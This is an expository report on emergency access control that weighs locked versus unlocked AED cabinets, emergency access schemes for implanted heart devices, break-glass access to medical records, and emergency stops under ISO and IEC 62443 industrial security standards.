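A bystander who finds someone collapsed rings 999. Once the call handler has confirmed a cardiac arrest nearby, they tell the caller where the nearest AED is and give the cabinet code. The handler cannot check who is calling, so a thief could get the code by inventing a cardiac arrest. The lock is therefore weak authentication, but it stops casual theft and leaves the ambulance service with a record of the call.

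A code lock can still keep out honest people. The person who runs for the AED is often not the one on the phone, and has to remember four digits while frightened and out of breath. If they forget, somebody has to make a second 999 call, as Resuscitation Council UK's *A consensus statement on AED cabinets* points out. The runner may have no phone, because the only one is on loudspeaker beside the patient. In rural areas there may be no signal at the cabinet.

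NHS England reviewed several reports of people who reached a cabinet but could not get a code, or whose ambulance control centre had the wrong one. If the door is stiff, a rescuer who has entered the right code may think it is wrong. *When every second counts* (2025), The Circuit's flyer for AED owners, lists this loss of confidence among the drawbacks of locks. The Welsh team found cabinets with rusted locks.

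Buzz, a news site at Bournemouth University, describes a cardiac arrest less than 50 metres from an AED. The emergency services gave a code, but the box stayed shut. Great Western Air Ambulance Charity's *Every second counts* reports that an off-duty critical care doctor at a gym took more than five minutes to reach an AED in a locked cabinet.

These cases show that lockouts happen, but not how often. An ambulance service could find out by recording, for each cardiac arrest where it gave a code, whether the cabinet opened and how long that took.

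### Theft, delay and a misleading comparison

*AED accessibility (benefits and harms of locked AED cabinets)* (Bray, Oonyu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main review of the evidence, which Oonyu led for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR). National resuscitation councils use ILCOR's recommendations to write their guidelines. The reviewers found ten relevant studies, six of them only conference abstracts or letters. None of the ten measured survival or any other patient outcome.

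Two of the ten studies concerned delay. At 78 sites in Poland, researchers acted out an emergency and timed how long it took to get the AED. The median delay was 42 seconds where they needed help from staff and zero where the device was freely accessible. A survey of 138 South Korean apartment complexes also estimated longer delivery times for locked devices, but ILCOR's *Data table* gives no times for it. Managers at 49 of the complexes had locked the AED away without adequate notices about the keys. Neither study timed a British-style cabinet with a code from the ambulance service.

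Rescuers can also get hurt opening locked cabinets. In Singapore, some cabinets keep a key behind glass that rescuers must break. First responders there described 50 attempts to fetch an AED, of which 45 succeeded, and 24 of the responders hurt themselves breaking the glass. Most of them had used a part of their body instead of the hammer. One said the injury had made them less willing to fetch an AED again.

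ILCOR's table also gives the available figures on theft and vandalism:

| Place and period | Devices | Cabinets | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2019–2022 | 31,938 in total | Locked | 0.34% stolen or vandalised |
| UK, 2019–2022 | (same registry) | Unlocked | 0.12% stolen or vandalised |
| Australia, 2022–2023 | 279 | Unlocked | 1.8% stolen, under 1% vandalised |
| US and Canada, 2000–2003 | 1,716 | Both kinds | 20 stolen, most from locked places |
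| Spain | 508 | Not stated | None stolen |
| Switzerland, 2008–2012 | 142 | Not stated | None stolen, three cases of tampering |

Losses were low everywhere. The Australian rate of 1.8% was higher than the British one, but it amounted to five of 279 defibrillators, three of which were recovered through tracking devices.

The text of ILCOR's summary reverses the two British figures in the table, giving the lower rate for locked cabinets, and the American Red Cross's *Early Access* repeats this. The table is probably right. NHS England reports that vandals damage unlocked cabinets less often than locked ones. The Circuit says that 76% of theft and vandalism incidents involved locked cabinets, which is close to the 74% that the table's rates would imply if the two kinds were equally common.

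The British figures can't show that locks fail or attract thieves, because owners choose where to fit locks and probably fit more of them where they expect trouble. Suppose thieves would take 1% of unlocked AEDs a year in rough areas and 0.1% in quiet ones, and that a lock halves the risk. If every owner in a rough area fits a lock and nobody in a quiet area does, the registry will show annual losses of 0.5% for locked cabinets and 0.1% for unlocked ones, even though the locks halved theft in the rough areas.

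The Circuit says many of the incidents at locked cabinets seem to have been desperate attempts to get the AED out in an emergency. A door broken for this reason is evidence that someone was locked out, but the registry counts it as vandalism, which makes locked cabinets look more prone to crime than they are.

An AED missing from its cabinet may have been taken to an emergency rather than stolen. Starling and colleagues followed up every public AED in Wales that went missing between February and November 2023. Of 8,027 AEDs, 37 went missing, and records showed that rescuers had taken 19 of these to emergencies. The team recovered 30, more than half of them from the police, ambulance crews and hospitals. Of the seven still missing, four had been taken to an emergency and the other three may have been stolen. Vandals damaged eight devices, in roughly equal numbers from locked and unlocked cabinets.

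### What 42 seconds costs

No study has compared survival with and without a lock, but the difference can be roughly estimated from the delay. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients with ventricular fibrillation who had collapsed in front of a witness. Of those who got their first shock within six minutes of the emergency call, 70% left hospital alive, compared with 33% of those who waited ten minutes or more. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% relative drop in the chance of survival (95% confidence interval 5% to 7%).

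The Polish delay of 42 seconds is 0.7 minutes. For a patient who would otherwise have had a 70% chance, the loss is

70% × (1 − 0.94^0.7) ≈ 3 percentage points

or about three more deaths for every 100 such patients. The confidence interval gives a range of 2.5 to 3.5. If only a quarter of the patients for whom someone fetches an AED have a shockable rhythm, as in Denmark, the cost is a little under one life per 100 uses.

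The other uncertainties are larger than the statistical range. A code might add no delay if the runner hears it before setting off and the door opens at once. A five-minute delay like the off-duty doctor's would cut the chance of survival from 70% to about 51%. The Dutch data are also observational, and patients who wait longer for a shock may differ in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for age, sex, time of day and type of location.

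Theft also leads to deaths, because the next rescuer finds an empty cabinet. Delay and theft do their harm in the same emergencies, so the expected-loss comparison from the start of this report does not depend here on how often those emergencies occur. This estimate favours the lock by assuming that it prevents every theft, that thieves would otherwise take 1.8% of devices a year, as in the Australian study, and that each cabinet then stays empty for a full year. Without the lock, rescuers would find no AED in 1.8% of emergencies. If survival in those cases fell from 70% to 33%, theft would cause about 0.7 extra deaths per 100 patients with ventricular fibrillation, compared with three from a 42-second delay every time. On these assumptions, a lock that adds more than about nine seconds on average does more harm than good.

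### Closed buildings and long distances

Many AEDs are out of reach for the simpler reason that their building has closed for the night. Suppose 100 people have a cardiac arrest near a registered AED. If the building is closed in 20 of those cases, rescuers can reach the device in only 80.

A cabinet code would not help those 20 people. If all 100 had ventricular fibrillation, and survival among the 20 also fell from 70% to 33%, closed buildings would cause about seven deaths, well above the estimate for the cabinet lock. That comparison is crude, because being near an AED doesn't mean anyone will fetch it. In CARES, an American registry of cardiac arrests, bystanders applied an AED in only 13.9% of arrests in public places in 2025.

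Distance is another obstacle. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that in the most deprived areas of England and Scotland, the round trip to the nearest AED available at all hours averages 1.8 kilometres. Even a fit runner would need several minutes for that. The review article *Cardiac Arrest* reports that in one French study only 19% of AEDs were accessible around the clock, and that in another 60% were suspected of not being ready to work immediately, mostly because of poor maintenance.

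Moving AEDs from inside buildings to their outside walls makes them reachable when the buildings are closed. An owner may agree to this only if the cabinet has a lock, because otherwise anyone passing at night could get at the device. Even in a coded cabinet, an AED outside a sports club is more useful at night than an unlocked one in the club's hallway.

### Current advice and the remaining case for locks

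ILCOR advises against locked cabinets. Where owners use them anyway, it wants clear instructions and as little delay as possible. In notes on its reasoning, ILCOR adds that codes should be available at all hours through the emergency call. It also concludes there that locks "only slightly deter theft and vandalism", which seems to rest on the reversed British figures. The corrected figures don't support even that slight benefit, though the comparison is too weak to rule it out.

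Resuscitation Council UK's statement, updated in August 2024, recommends unlocked cabinets without listing exceptions. It suggests cameras, tracking devices and clear return labels to protect against loss. The London Ambulance Service's *Unlocked defibrillator cabinets allow immediate access in an emergency* (2025) also tells owners not to use locks, and reports fewer than ten cases of theft or vandalism a year among more than 9,000 devices in London. However, it quotes wording from the council, probably from an earlier version of the statement, that accepts a lock after a careful risk assessment of the location. The American Red Cross also prefers unlocked cabinets and mentions an alarm as a compromise. An alarm does not slow the rescuer down and may bring help.

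*Locked vs. unlocked AED cabinets* (Didcoe, Pavey-Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the best defence of locks. It comes from Western Australia's ambulance service, whose network has more than 10,000 AEDs. About 28% are available at all hours, in cabinets with combination locks. Callers get the code during the emergency call, so an ambulance is already on its way when the cabinet opens, and the service knows which device needs new pads afterwards. In 2023, 43% of patients in public places had pads from a community AED on their chest before the ambulance arrived. This figure shows that a network with locks can work well, but not whether removing the locks would improve it.

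Didcoe's team also argue that many owners would not put an AED outdoors without a lock. Private organisations pay for most of the devices, and some in Western Australia have withdrawn theirs after theft or vandalism. The team suggest that the choice for such owners may be "locked vs no PAD" (public access defibrillator).

Bray and Perkins (2024), in *Reply to locked vs. unlocked AED cabinets*, answer that a rescuer at a locked cabinet needs a phone to get the code and may lose minutes doing so. They include a photograph of a keypad cabinet that someone had smashed open. They concede that they found no data linking open access to more use of AEDs or better outcomes.

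The dispute depends largely on how many owners would remove their AEDs if locks were banned. Based on the Dutch survival figures, a 42-second delay leads to three more deaths per 100 patients with ventricular fibrillation, while having no AED at all leads to about 37 more. A ban would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it led more than about 8% of owners to remove their devices and no other AED was close by. Nobody seems to have measured that share, and Didcoe's team rightly call for research on it. Until someone measures it, an ambulance service can recommend unlocked cabinets and still accept locked ones on its register.

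Some owners lock their cabinets for reasons that have little to do with the likelihood of theft. Resuscitation Council UK's *Public Access to Defibrillators* (2023) criticises insurers for being inconsistent about covering AEDs in unlocked cabinets. A village hall committee that cannot insure an unlocked device may fit a lock even if nobody in the village has ever stolen one. Changing the insurers' terms would remove that reason without asking the committee to take a financial risk.

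Theft is a real risk in a few places. Thieves took AEDs from 24 London Underground stations between 2015 and 2023, according to SW Londoner, a local news site. Transport for London says all its AEDs should be in unlocked cabinets, but it has moved some at stations that have had thefts or frequent anti-social behaviour, or that don't have to be staffed.

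## Implanted heart devices and medical records: access for an unknown rescuer

An implantable defibrillator is a small computer in the chest that monitors the heart and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. A public defibrillator also checks the rhythm before giving a shock, but a bystander has to start it. Over 100,000 Americans receive an implantable defibrillator each year, according to *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)* (Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar, 2013).

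The device starts itself, so the access question is who may change its settings or switch it off. Doctors do this by radio with a machine called a programmer. The patient's own clinic can arrange a password in advance, but an unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital that has no record of them and does not know the password. According to *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010), staff must switch off the defibrillator before an emergency operation so that it does not give a shock by mistake.

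Early devices were too open. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed that a defibrillator then in use accepted commands without adequate authentication, and that a stranger could use it to harm the patient. Their companion paper, *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (2008), sets out how security and privacy conflict with safety and usefulness in such devices. The researchers also told patients not to be alarmed. Schneier, in *Hacking Medical Devices*, quotes their statement that they knew of no patient harmed by a malicious attack.

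In the earlier formula, W (the number of wrongful attempts) seemed close to zero, but H (the harm from each) could be a death. Former US vice president Dick Cheney had the wireless link on his implant disabled. This is the strictest access control available, but it also blocks any doctor who needs the link.

### The magnet

Many implants already have an emergency control that requires no code. When a doctor holds a magnet over the chest, the device switches to a preset mode. A defibrillator typically stops giving shocks, and a pacemaker typically paces the heart at a fixed rate. The effect usually lasts only while the magnet stays in place.

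A magnet works immediately and needs no network, but anyone can buy one. *Balancing Security and Safety*, a 2026 review of emergency access to implants by James, Schmitt and colleagues, warns that being close to the patient is weak evidence of authority in a crowded place. The main safeguard is that a magnet can do little. It cannot read the patient's data or write a new treatment plan, so a doctor who needs to do either must still get access to the implant's radio.

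The review also covers emergency passwords and authorisation by the manufacturer. Staff may have to recall a password they have hardly ever used, for a device that stays in the body for many years. A manufacturer can check who is asking, but only if the hospital can reach it in time. Denning, Fu and Kohno, in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, give the example of a clinician abroad who cannot perform a life-saving operation because they cannot contact the prescribing doctor's office. Researchers have therefore looked for keys that are always with the patient.

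### Access for anyone close enough

*Proximity-based Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices*, by Rasmussen, Castelluccia and colleagues, proposed that the implant should measure its distance from the programmer. The implant sends a challenge and times the reply, part of which travels as ultrasound. Sound travels about 1.5 millimetres through body tissue in a millionth of a second, and nobody can speed it up, so a distant device cannot reply in time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Keeping Pacemakers Safe from Hackers* (2009), the implant would normally be reachable from up to 10 metres away after a series of authentication steps, but would follow a different rule in an emergency.

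The patient carries nothing that could get lost, and the method works just as well if they are in a coma. But the hospital needs a programmer with the right ultrasound equipment. The implant also needs shielding against radio interference, which Rostami and colleagues consider a drawback because it complicates the design.

Denning and colleagues object that attackers have often extended the range of supposedly short-range technologies. They also worry that someone could hide equipment where patients will pass close by. A timing check works well against the first problem because it measures the distance instead of relying on the signal being too weak to travel far. It doesn't prevent the second, because the hidden equipment really is close.

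### The heartbeat as a key

The heart-to-heart scheme of Rostami and colleagues requires touch. Its authors reason that anyone who can touch a patient can already harm or cure them, so the implant may as well trust that person. It works as follows:

1. The doctor places the programmer's electrodes on the patient's skin.
2. The implant and the programmer both record the heartbeat for about 15 seconds.
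3. Each measures the time between successive beats and keeps only the last four binary digits of each measurement. These reflect tiny variations that are effectively random.
4. Each side commits to its digits in sealed form before either reveals them, so that an impostor cannot wait for the implant's answer and copy it.
5. If the two sets nearly match, the implant grants access. The access ends when the programmer loses contact with the skin.

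A pulse of 60 beats a minute gives about 60 random digits in 15 seconds, far too many to guess exactly. But two genuine readings never agree perfectly, so the scheme has to tolerate some mismatches. It gives less weight to digits that often differ between genuine readings, such as the last digit, which differs about 8% of the time, compared with only about 1% for the fourth from last. With this tolerance, a stranger who guesses has about one chance in 370 million of getting in, and the implant wrongly rejects a genuine programmer about once in 10,000 attempts. Interfering with a genuine session as well can at most double an attacker's chance of getting in.

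The method works for a patient in a coma, who still has a heartbeat. If the trace goes flat, there is nothing to match, and the implant accepts any programmer. The authors defend this by arguing that such events are rare and that the medical crisis puts the patient in far more danger than an attacker does. A condition check that removes authentication is easy to justify here, because a patient with a flat trace will die within minutes without help.

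The scheme depends on nobody being able to read the heartbeat accurately without touching the patient. Cameras can detect a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, but when Rostami and colleagues tested the best-known system of this kind, it revealed nothing useful about the key. *e-SAFE*, the 2018 scheme that uses the patient's smartphone, cites later work that inferred the heart signal from a video of a person's face. Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues also discussed whether only touch can reveal the intervals between heartbeats, in *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices*. Until someone settles the question, a cautious designer would not rely on the heartbeat alone.

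*Finger-to-Heart (F2H)* uses a scan of the patient's fingertip instead, so the doctor needs no password or token. This also works if the patient is in a coma, though presumably not if their hands are badly burned. A stolen copy of a fingerprint stays useful because fingerprints never change, whereas a heartbeat recording is out of date within seconds.

### A guard that opens access when it comes off

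A patient who carries a password on a card or bracelet may lose it in the accident that makes it necessary. In the design by Denning and colleagues, the patient instead wears a small computer, perhaps on the wrist, that acts as a guard. While the guard is present, the implant accepts only programmers that the guard has approved. The guard can hold a list of approved programmers, such as those at the patient's clinic. When the guard is missing, the implant accepts any programmer.

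An emergency doctor gains access by taking off the patient's wristband. If the patient has lost it, broken it or let its battery run down, access is already open. The Airbus cockpit door also unlocks when its power fails, but a pilot inside can refuse entry, while an unconscious patient cannot stop anyone from removing the wristband.

The implant has to detect whether the guard is present. In one version, the guard sends it regular encrypted messages, and the implant opens access when they stop. More frequent messages let the implant open access sooner in an emergency, but they drain its battery faster, and only a surgeon can replace it. The guard also has to sense a pulse to count as present, because otherwise a guard in the patient's handbag could lock out a doctor who didn't know it was there.

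This design also has a security weakness, which *e-SAFE* criticises. Someone who made the implant register the guard as absent would get the same access as a rescuer. The guard could sound an alarm if it detected interference, but the patient would then have to respond. The inventors built only a software simulation and said that nobody should deploy the design yet.

Still, forgetting the guard is much less serious than forgetting a password bracelet. Suppose patients leave either one at home one day in ten. A missing bracelet would lock doctors out in a tenth of emergencies, whereas a missing guard would leave patients unprotected a tenth of the time against a kind of attack that nobody was known to have suffered as of 2008.

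### The patient's phone and finger

*e-SAFE* uses the patient's ordinary smartphone to control access to the implant. During a routine visit, the doctor's programmer sends the patient's phone a certificate showing that the doctor is genuine. The phone replies with an encrypted number and sends a random message to the doctor's own phone. The doctor types that message into the programmer, which combines the number and the message into a key. If the doctor then changes the treatment, the patient's phone keeps a signed record of the command.

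When the patient is in a coma, the doctor presses the patient's finger to the phone to unlock it, then uses the phone to complete the exchange. This doesn't work if the phone has a dead battery, is smashed or is still in the car. Many phones also require a passcode after a restart, even if the fingerprint matches. A new phone can take over if someone enters the implant's master key, which comes with the manufacturer's documents, but an unconscious patient cannot say where those are. The scheme does not cover a lost phone and an unconscious owner together, although one car crash could easily cause both.

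| Scheme | Patient in a coma | Something lost or broken | Who else could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close range | Works | Patient carries nothing; hospital needs the equipment | Anyone who gets close |
| Heartbeat match | Works; fully open if the trace goes flat | Patient carries nothing; hospital needs the equipment | Anyone who can touch the patient for 15 seconds |
| Worn guard | Staff take it off | Access opens | Anyone in radio range while it is off |
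| Phone and fingerprint | Staff use the patient's finger | Access stays closed until a new phone is paired | Someone with the phone, the finger and a doctor's credentials |

The phone scheme is the only one of the four that reliably records which doctor gave a command, but also the only one that can shut out every rescuer if the patient loses a single object. James and colleagues argue more generally that no mechanism can offer the most security, the fastest treatment and the clearest accountability together. They say they deduced their claims about delay in clinics from technical limits and research on human error. Nobody seems to have timed these schemes in a real emergency department.

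### What patients and regulators want

Denning and colleagues asked patients at a Boston heart clinic about such designs. They interviewed 17 people and reported on 13, nine with pacemakers and four with defibrillators. The average age was about 68. Eleven of the 13 gave usable ratings of eight mock-ups, so one person's opinion moves a result by nine percentage points.

Nobody disliked the device that staff would hold against the patient's body, but only three people liked it. The favourite, with five votes, was a wristband that also called an ambulance in a cardiac emergency and warned of strong magnets, though three people disliked it. Nobody liked the plain wristband, which offered only security. Six people disliked a password tattooed on the skin as a visible barcode. One Jewish participant said it brought concentration camps to mind.

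Some participants objected to an implant that would automatically allow access when it sensed an emergency, because it would not notify them. Others feared that a hospital would lack the right scanner. Ten of the 12 who gave a clear answer were unconcerned that someone might change their device's settings without permission, and one said, "Anybody that wants to get to me that bad, be my guest." Yet seven of nine thought that future devices should have some protection.

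The researchers worked out that three of the designs together would give nine of the 11 people something they liked: the device held against the body, the emergency wristband and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. This choice suits patients in a clinic but could slow down an ambulance crew, who would have to find out which system the patient had. A single method that every hospital knows would probably be safer, even if fewer patients liked it.

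Regulators have tended to state the aim and leave the method to manufacturers. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration advised that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device meant for use in an emergency. It has since replaced that guidance. James and colleagues think that progress depends as much on standards and governance as on inventions, because every method of emergency access shifts risk between patients, doctors, manufacturers and regulators.

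### Breaking the glass on a medical record

The new doctor may need the same unconscious patient's medical records to learn about allergies or earlier operations. Hospitals usually let staff see only the records of patients they are treating. US health privacy rules require organisations that hold electronic records to have a procedure for accessing those records in an emergency, and break-glass access is a common way to provide one.

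A typical system first denies the doctor access and offers an override. The doctor selects it and states a reason, and the record opens immediately. The system logs who opened it, when and why, and may alert a privacy officer. Somebody later checks whether the doctor had a good reason to look. The override skips the check on whether the doctor may see this record, but the doctor has already been identified by logging in.

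Dean Povey first argued for this approach in *Optimistic Security* (1999). Fixed permissions fail when events differ from what the administrator expected, as in disasters and medical emergencies. Povey therefore proposed letting people exceed their permissions and enforcing the rules afterwards. Administrators would look for unreasonable access, undo improper changes, and dismiss or prosecute the people responsible.

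This works only if the administrators can find the unreasonable cases. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg tested that in 2006 with access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff had used the exception route to open the records of roughly half the patients in the data, which Røstad and Edsberg concluded was far too common to count as an exception. The log was too big to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave were stock phrases that gave reviewers no useful information.

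### How routine use defeats the review

Some invented figures show why volume matters so much. Suppose a hospital's reviewers can examine 200 overrides a month, chosen at random, and recognise half of the improper ones they examine. If staff use N overrides a month, and N is at least 200, the chance of catching any particular improper one is

(200 ÷ N) × 0.5

If the number of overrides rises from 200 to 20,000, the chance of catching someone who looks up a neighbour's record falls from 50% to 0.5%. The punishment would then have to be 100 times as severe to deter that person equally, but a hospital that already dismisses snoopers can't punish them much more severely.

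Routine use also makes each case harder to judge. An override at midnight by a doctor from another department stands out when overrides are rare, but it looks like ordinary work when every doctor uses them daily, and reviewers then recognise fewer than half of the improper cases. Staff also learn to click through the warning without stopping to think.

Reviewers can improve on random sampling by starting with staff who opened the record of a colleague, a relative or a celebrity. But the more lasting remedy is to reduce the number of overrides. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the informative reasons in the log to find out which access staff regularly need, and then granting it in the normal way. If a ward overrides the rules every morning just to prepare for the day's admissions, its permissions are wrong. Correcting them lets those staff in without a warning, but it leaves a log short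 enough for someone to read.

### Showing less after an override

Two proposals from 2026 would limit the damage an improper override can do, making it less important to detect one. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, mentioned earlier, proposes using the patient's measurements to decide which records to reveal. The doctor logs in, identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint, and connects sensors for measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Software infers the type of emergency and looks up the relevant categories of record. An outside authority then issues a signed, time-limited pass for those categories only.

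In simulations with artificial records, the system revealed 22% of the records for an injured patient with 500 records and 4.5% for a patient with low blood sugar and 1,000 records. For cardiac arrest, it revealed 84 of 500 records, or about 17%. These figures don't measure whether the system hides the right records. The authors assigned the categories themselves, and no doctor tried to treat anyone using the records revealed. The system could, for example, hide a dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic if it was recorded in the notes of a dental visit that nobody had labelled as relevant to trauma.

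A snooper in an office would find the system much harder to fool than a text box where the user types a reason, because it requires a patient with abnormal readings. But it can also fail in more ways, since the sensors, the biometric match and the outside authority all have to work before the doctor sees anything. A confused patient with normal readings may not qualify. A hospital could keep an ordinary override for such cases, but it would have to review how the override is used.

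Alnour and colleagues describe an ambulance doctor who logs in with only a smartcard. They limit what the doctor can do instead of which medical episodes the doctor can see. Their software sorts tasks into must-have, nice-to-have and optional, and it can separate the right to read a diagnosis from the right to delete it. In six modelled scenarios from healthcare and industry, it balanced risk and usefulness better than standard permissions based on job role. Administrators can approve the settings for "emergency in an ambulance" in advance, so the limits need not add any delay. The limits apply to real doctors as well as impostors, because the system cannot distinguish between them.

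### Silence as permission

Hospital overrides work only if the hospital can read its own records. If a patient stores records online, encrypted with a key that only the patient has, the storage company cannot open them for a doctor. In *SoK*, a survey of how people log in to encrypted services and recover lost accounts, Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) describe an unavoidable trade-off in which whatever makes recovery easier for the owner also makes it easier for an attacker.

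Alessandra Scafuro proposed a way round this in *Break-glass Encryption* (2019). In an emergency, someone without the key can ask to open the data. The owner receives an alert, and if the owner does not refuse in time, the data opens. The encryption can be broken this way only once, and the owner can detect it afterwards. Scafuro presented the scheme as proof that this is possible and called it largely impractical.

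Break-glass encryption grants access if the owner does not object. This suits an owner who has lost the key but is otherwise well, but it exposes an incapacitated owner, who cannot object to anyone. A thief who learns that the owner is in hospital can gain access by making the same request as a doctor. The emergency code on an airliner's cockpit door also works if the pilots do not object, but only a few crew members know that code.

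No waiting period is both short enough for a rescuer and long enough for every owner to object. A doctor in an emergency department needs the records within minutes, but a wait that short would expose the records of anyone who was asleep or on a flight. A wait of several days would protect those owners but would be too long for the doctor. Letting a relative or friend object on the owner's behalf might help. Blessing and colleagues think trusted contacts are worth reconsidering for account recovery, though in an emergency the contact would also have to be awake and reachable.

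### Punishment and repair

Povey's argument relies on punishing the person responsible and undoing the change afterwards. Punishment works fairly well for hospital records, since staff can lose their jobs, as long as the log is short enough to review. An altered prescription can be corrected if a colleague notices before the patient takes the drug. Disclosure cannot be undone, for example when a neighbour learns a patient's diagnosis.

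Break-glass access is a reasonable default for reading medical records but a poor one for reprogramming a heart implant, because it relies on identifying and punishing misuse afterwards. An attacker who reaches the implant by radio may have no employer to discipline them, and a heartbeat match would show only that someone had touched the patient. Even a perfect record, such as the signed commands in *e-SAFE*, would identify the attacker only after the patient's heart had stopped.

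An implant's protection has to work before a command takes effect, and it must not depend on anything the patient could lose. Requiring contact with the body meets both conditions. Designers can also limit what a stranger touching the patient can do, as the magnet does. Pausing the shocks during an operation is fairly safe when the surgical team has a defibrillator in the room, and the pause ends when they remove the magnet. A lasting change to the treatment is more dangerous and usually less urgent, so there is often time to call the patient's clinic first.

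## Emergency stops on machines and trains

Most factory machines are harmless when stopped, whereas a pacemaker that stops may kill the patient. A machine's emergency control can therefore be simple. It is usually a red button on a yellow background, and anyone who can reach it may press it.

Trains have emergency stops too, and some of them work by radio. If a radio stop doesn't require authentication, people who have never been near the train can trigger it.

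### What the button must do

The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, which rules out a code or a confirmation screen. On a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second, a trapped sleeve would travel two metres in the four seconds it takes to type a PIN.

The stop must work at all times and override every other function, whatever mode the machine is in, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire. ISO's 1996 edition already had the override rule.

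Designers must also make the stop safe enough that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing the button. If stopping one part of a machine would endanger someone at another part, the designers have to solve that problem in advance, when they have months to think about it, rather than leave a frightened worker to make a difficult judgement.

A button normally stops the whole machine. On a line of linked machines, designers may give each button its own area if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. Workers must then be able to see which area a button covers, ideally from its position or a pictogram. ISO wants this to be clear without instructions or prior knowledge, so a visitor should be able to use the button as well as an operator.

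A shroud around the button or careful placement helps prevent accidental presses, but not deliberate ones. A bored employee can halt the line, but the usual result is some lost output and a talk with the supervisor.

Under the ISO standard, designers may not use an emergency stop button in place of guards or other safeguards. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and a worker whose arm is caught in a press may be unable to reach it. The standard does not apply to hand-held machines, or to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

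### Restarting takes longer on purpose

An emergency stop latches. Once someone presses the button, the machine ignores start commands until a person deliberately releases the button by hand. Releasing it must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate command. Autoland, by contrast, gives control back as soon as someone presses disconnect, because an aircraft in flight always needs something to fly it.

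| Step | What ISO requires | What an owner can add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | One human action, possible at all times | A shroud against accidental presses |
| Reset | Deliberate release by hand, after an inspection | A button that releases only with a key |
| Restart | A separate start command | A login or a supervisor's approval |

Requiring both a release and a separate start command protects people who are out of sight. A mechanic may be leaning into the far side of the machine when a colleague, seeing nothing wrong, pulls the button out again. If that alone started the motor, the mechanic could lose a hand.

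ISO makes restarting a machine slower than stopping it but does not specify who may restart it. Many owners allow only trained staff to do so, which makes sense because a delay in stopping a machine may leave a worker maimed, while a delay in restarting it usually loses only production time.

Locking the restart can cause a problem when a person is still trapped after the machine has stopped. If a hand is caught between two rollers, somebody may have to turn the rollers backwards to free it, and can't do so if an absent manager has the key. On some machines the emergency stop can itself reverse the motion, though the ISO standard doesn't cover the details of reversal. An owner who locks the restart should make sure that anyone present can free a trapped person without the key.

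### When stopping is the danger

Cutting the power is not always safe. Some machine tools hold a spinning steel part in place with a magnet, called a magnetic chuck, and the part could fly off if the magnet lost power. ISO says it can be necessary to keep such equipment running during a stop. It distinguishes a category 0 stop, which removes power from the moving parts at once, from a category 1 stop, which uses power to stop them and then removes it. The designer chooses between them in the risk assessment.

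Where a train stops also matters. On 6 November 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese night express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. The crew followed the railway's rule and stopped the train. It could not restart, smoke filled the tunnel, and 30 people died. Three years earlier, another crew had driven a burning train out of the same tunnel without loss of life, and the railway had disciplined them for breaking the rule. After the 1972 fire, the railway changed the rule to have crews drive out of a tunnel before stopping.

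Passengers who pull an emergency handle face the same problem, because they may not know that the train is in a tunnel or on a bridge. European rules for modern trains give the driver about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm, which lets the train continue to a safer place. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes.

A train's emergency handle resembles the emergency code on an Airbus cockpit door, which also takes effect unless someone at the controls objects. Unlike the code, the handle is open to everyone, and the driver's power to postpone the stop is useful only if the driver is fit and well-meaning. A factory stop button has no such override. ISO can omit it because the designer of a stationary machine has far more chance to make every stop safe.

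### Passwords in the control room

In a chemical plant, many emergency actions go through a computer. An operator may need to close a valve or shut down a pump from a touchscreen that the plant's security staff want to protect with a password. Security measures taken from office computing can cause problems in such systems. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, gives the example of a customer's IT team that locked down the control server.

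The IEC 62443 series is the main set of international standards for industrial security. One part, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), or IEC 62443-3-3, covers whole control systems. According to its introduction, protecting a plant against attackers must not put the plant's essential functions, including emergency procedures, at risk. It adds that office security measures, as companies often install them, carry that risk.

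Clause 4.2 requires that access controls not prevent essential functions from operating. The system must not lock the accounts that people use for those functions, even temporarily, and a login requirement must not prevent the automatic safety systems described earlier from starting.

The standard also applies this idea to particular controls. Systems should limit repeated wrong passwords and lock screens after a period of inactivity, except at operator stations where someone may have to respond immediately. At its highest security level, the standard calls for two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the process, but it advises against this where an immediate response is needed, such as in an emergency shutdown.

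Much depends on which functions count as essential. Rockwell Automation's manual *Develop Secure High Availability Systems* defines them as the operations needed to maintain human safety, environmental protection, equipment health and availability, but leaves each customer to identify the specific functions in its own plant. If a plant owner leaves an emergency valve off the list, operators may not learn of the omission until the system asks them to log in during a leak. According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview of the series by the industry alliance ISAGCA, the owner is ultimately accountable for operating the system securely.

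A companion part covers individual components such as controllers and touchscreens. Its American edition, ISA (2018), states in clause 5.3.2 that user authentication "should not hamper fast, local emergency actions". Clause 5.4.2 applies the same principle to devices that identify themselves to one another.

The component standard requires components to be able to authenticate people on every interface that people can use, including push buttons. The exception for emergencies is only in the guidance, which uses "should" and is not binding, so a supplier who read only the requirement could put a login in front of a stop command. Clause 4.2 of the system standard prevents that if somebody has listed the stop as essential, and the component standard refers to the same constraints. A European draft amendment, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify the component standard's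 clause on essential functions.

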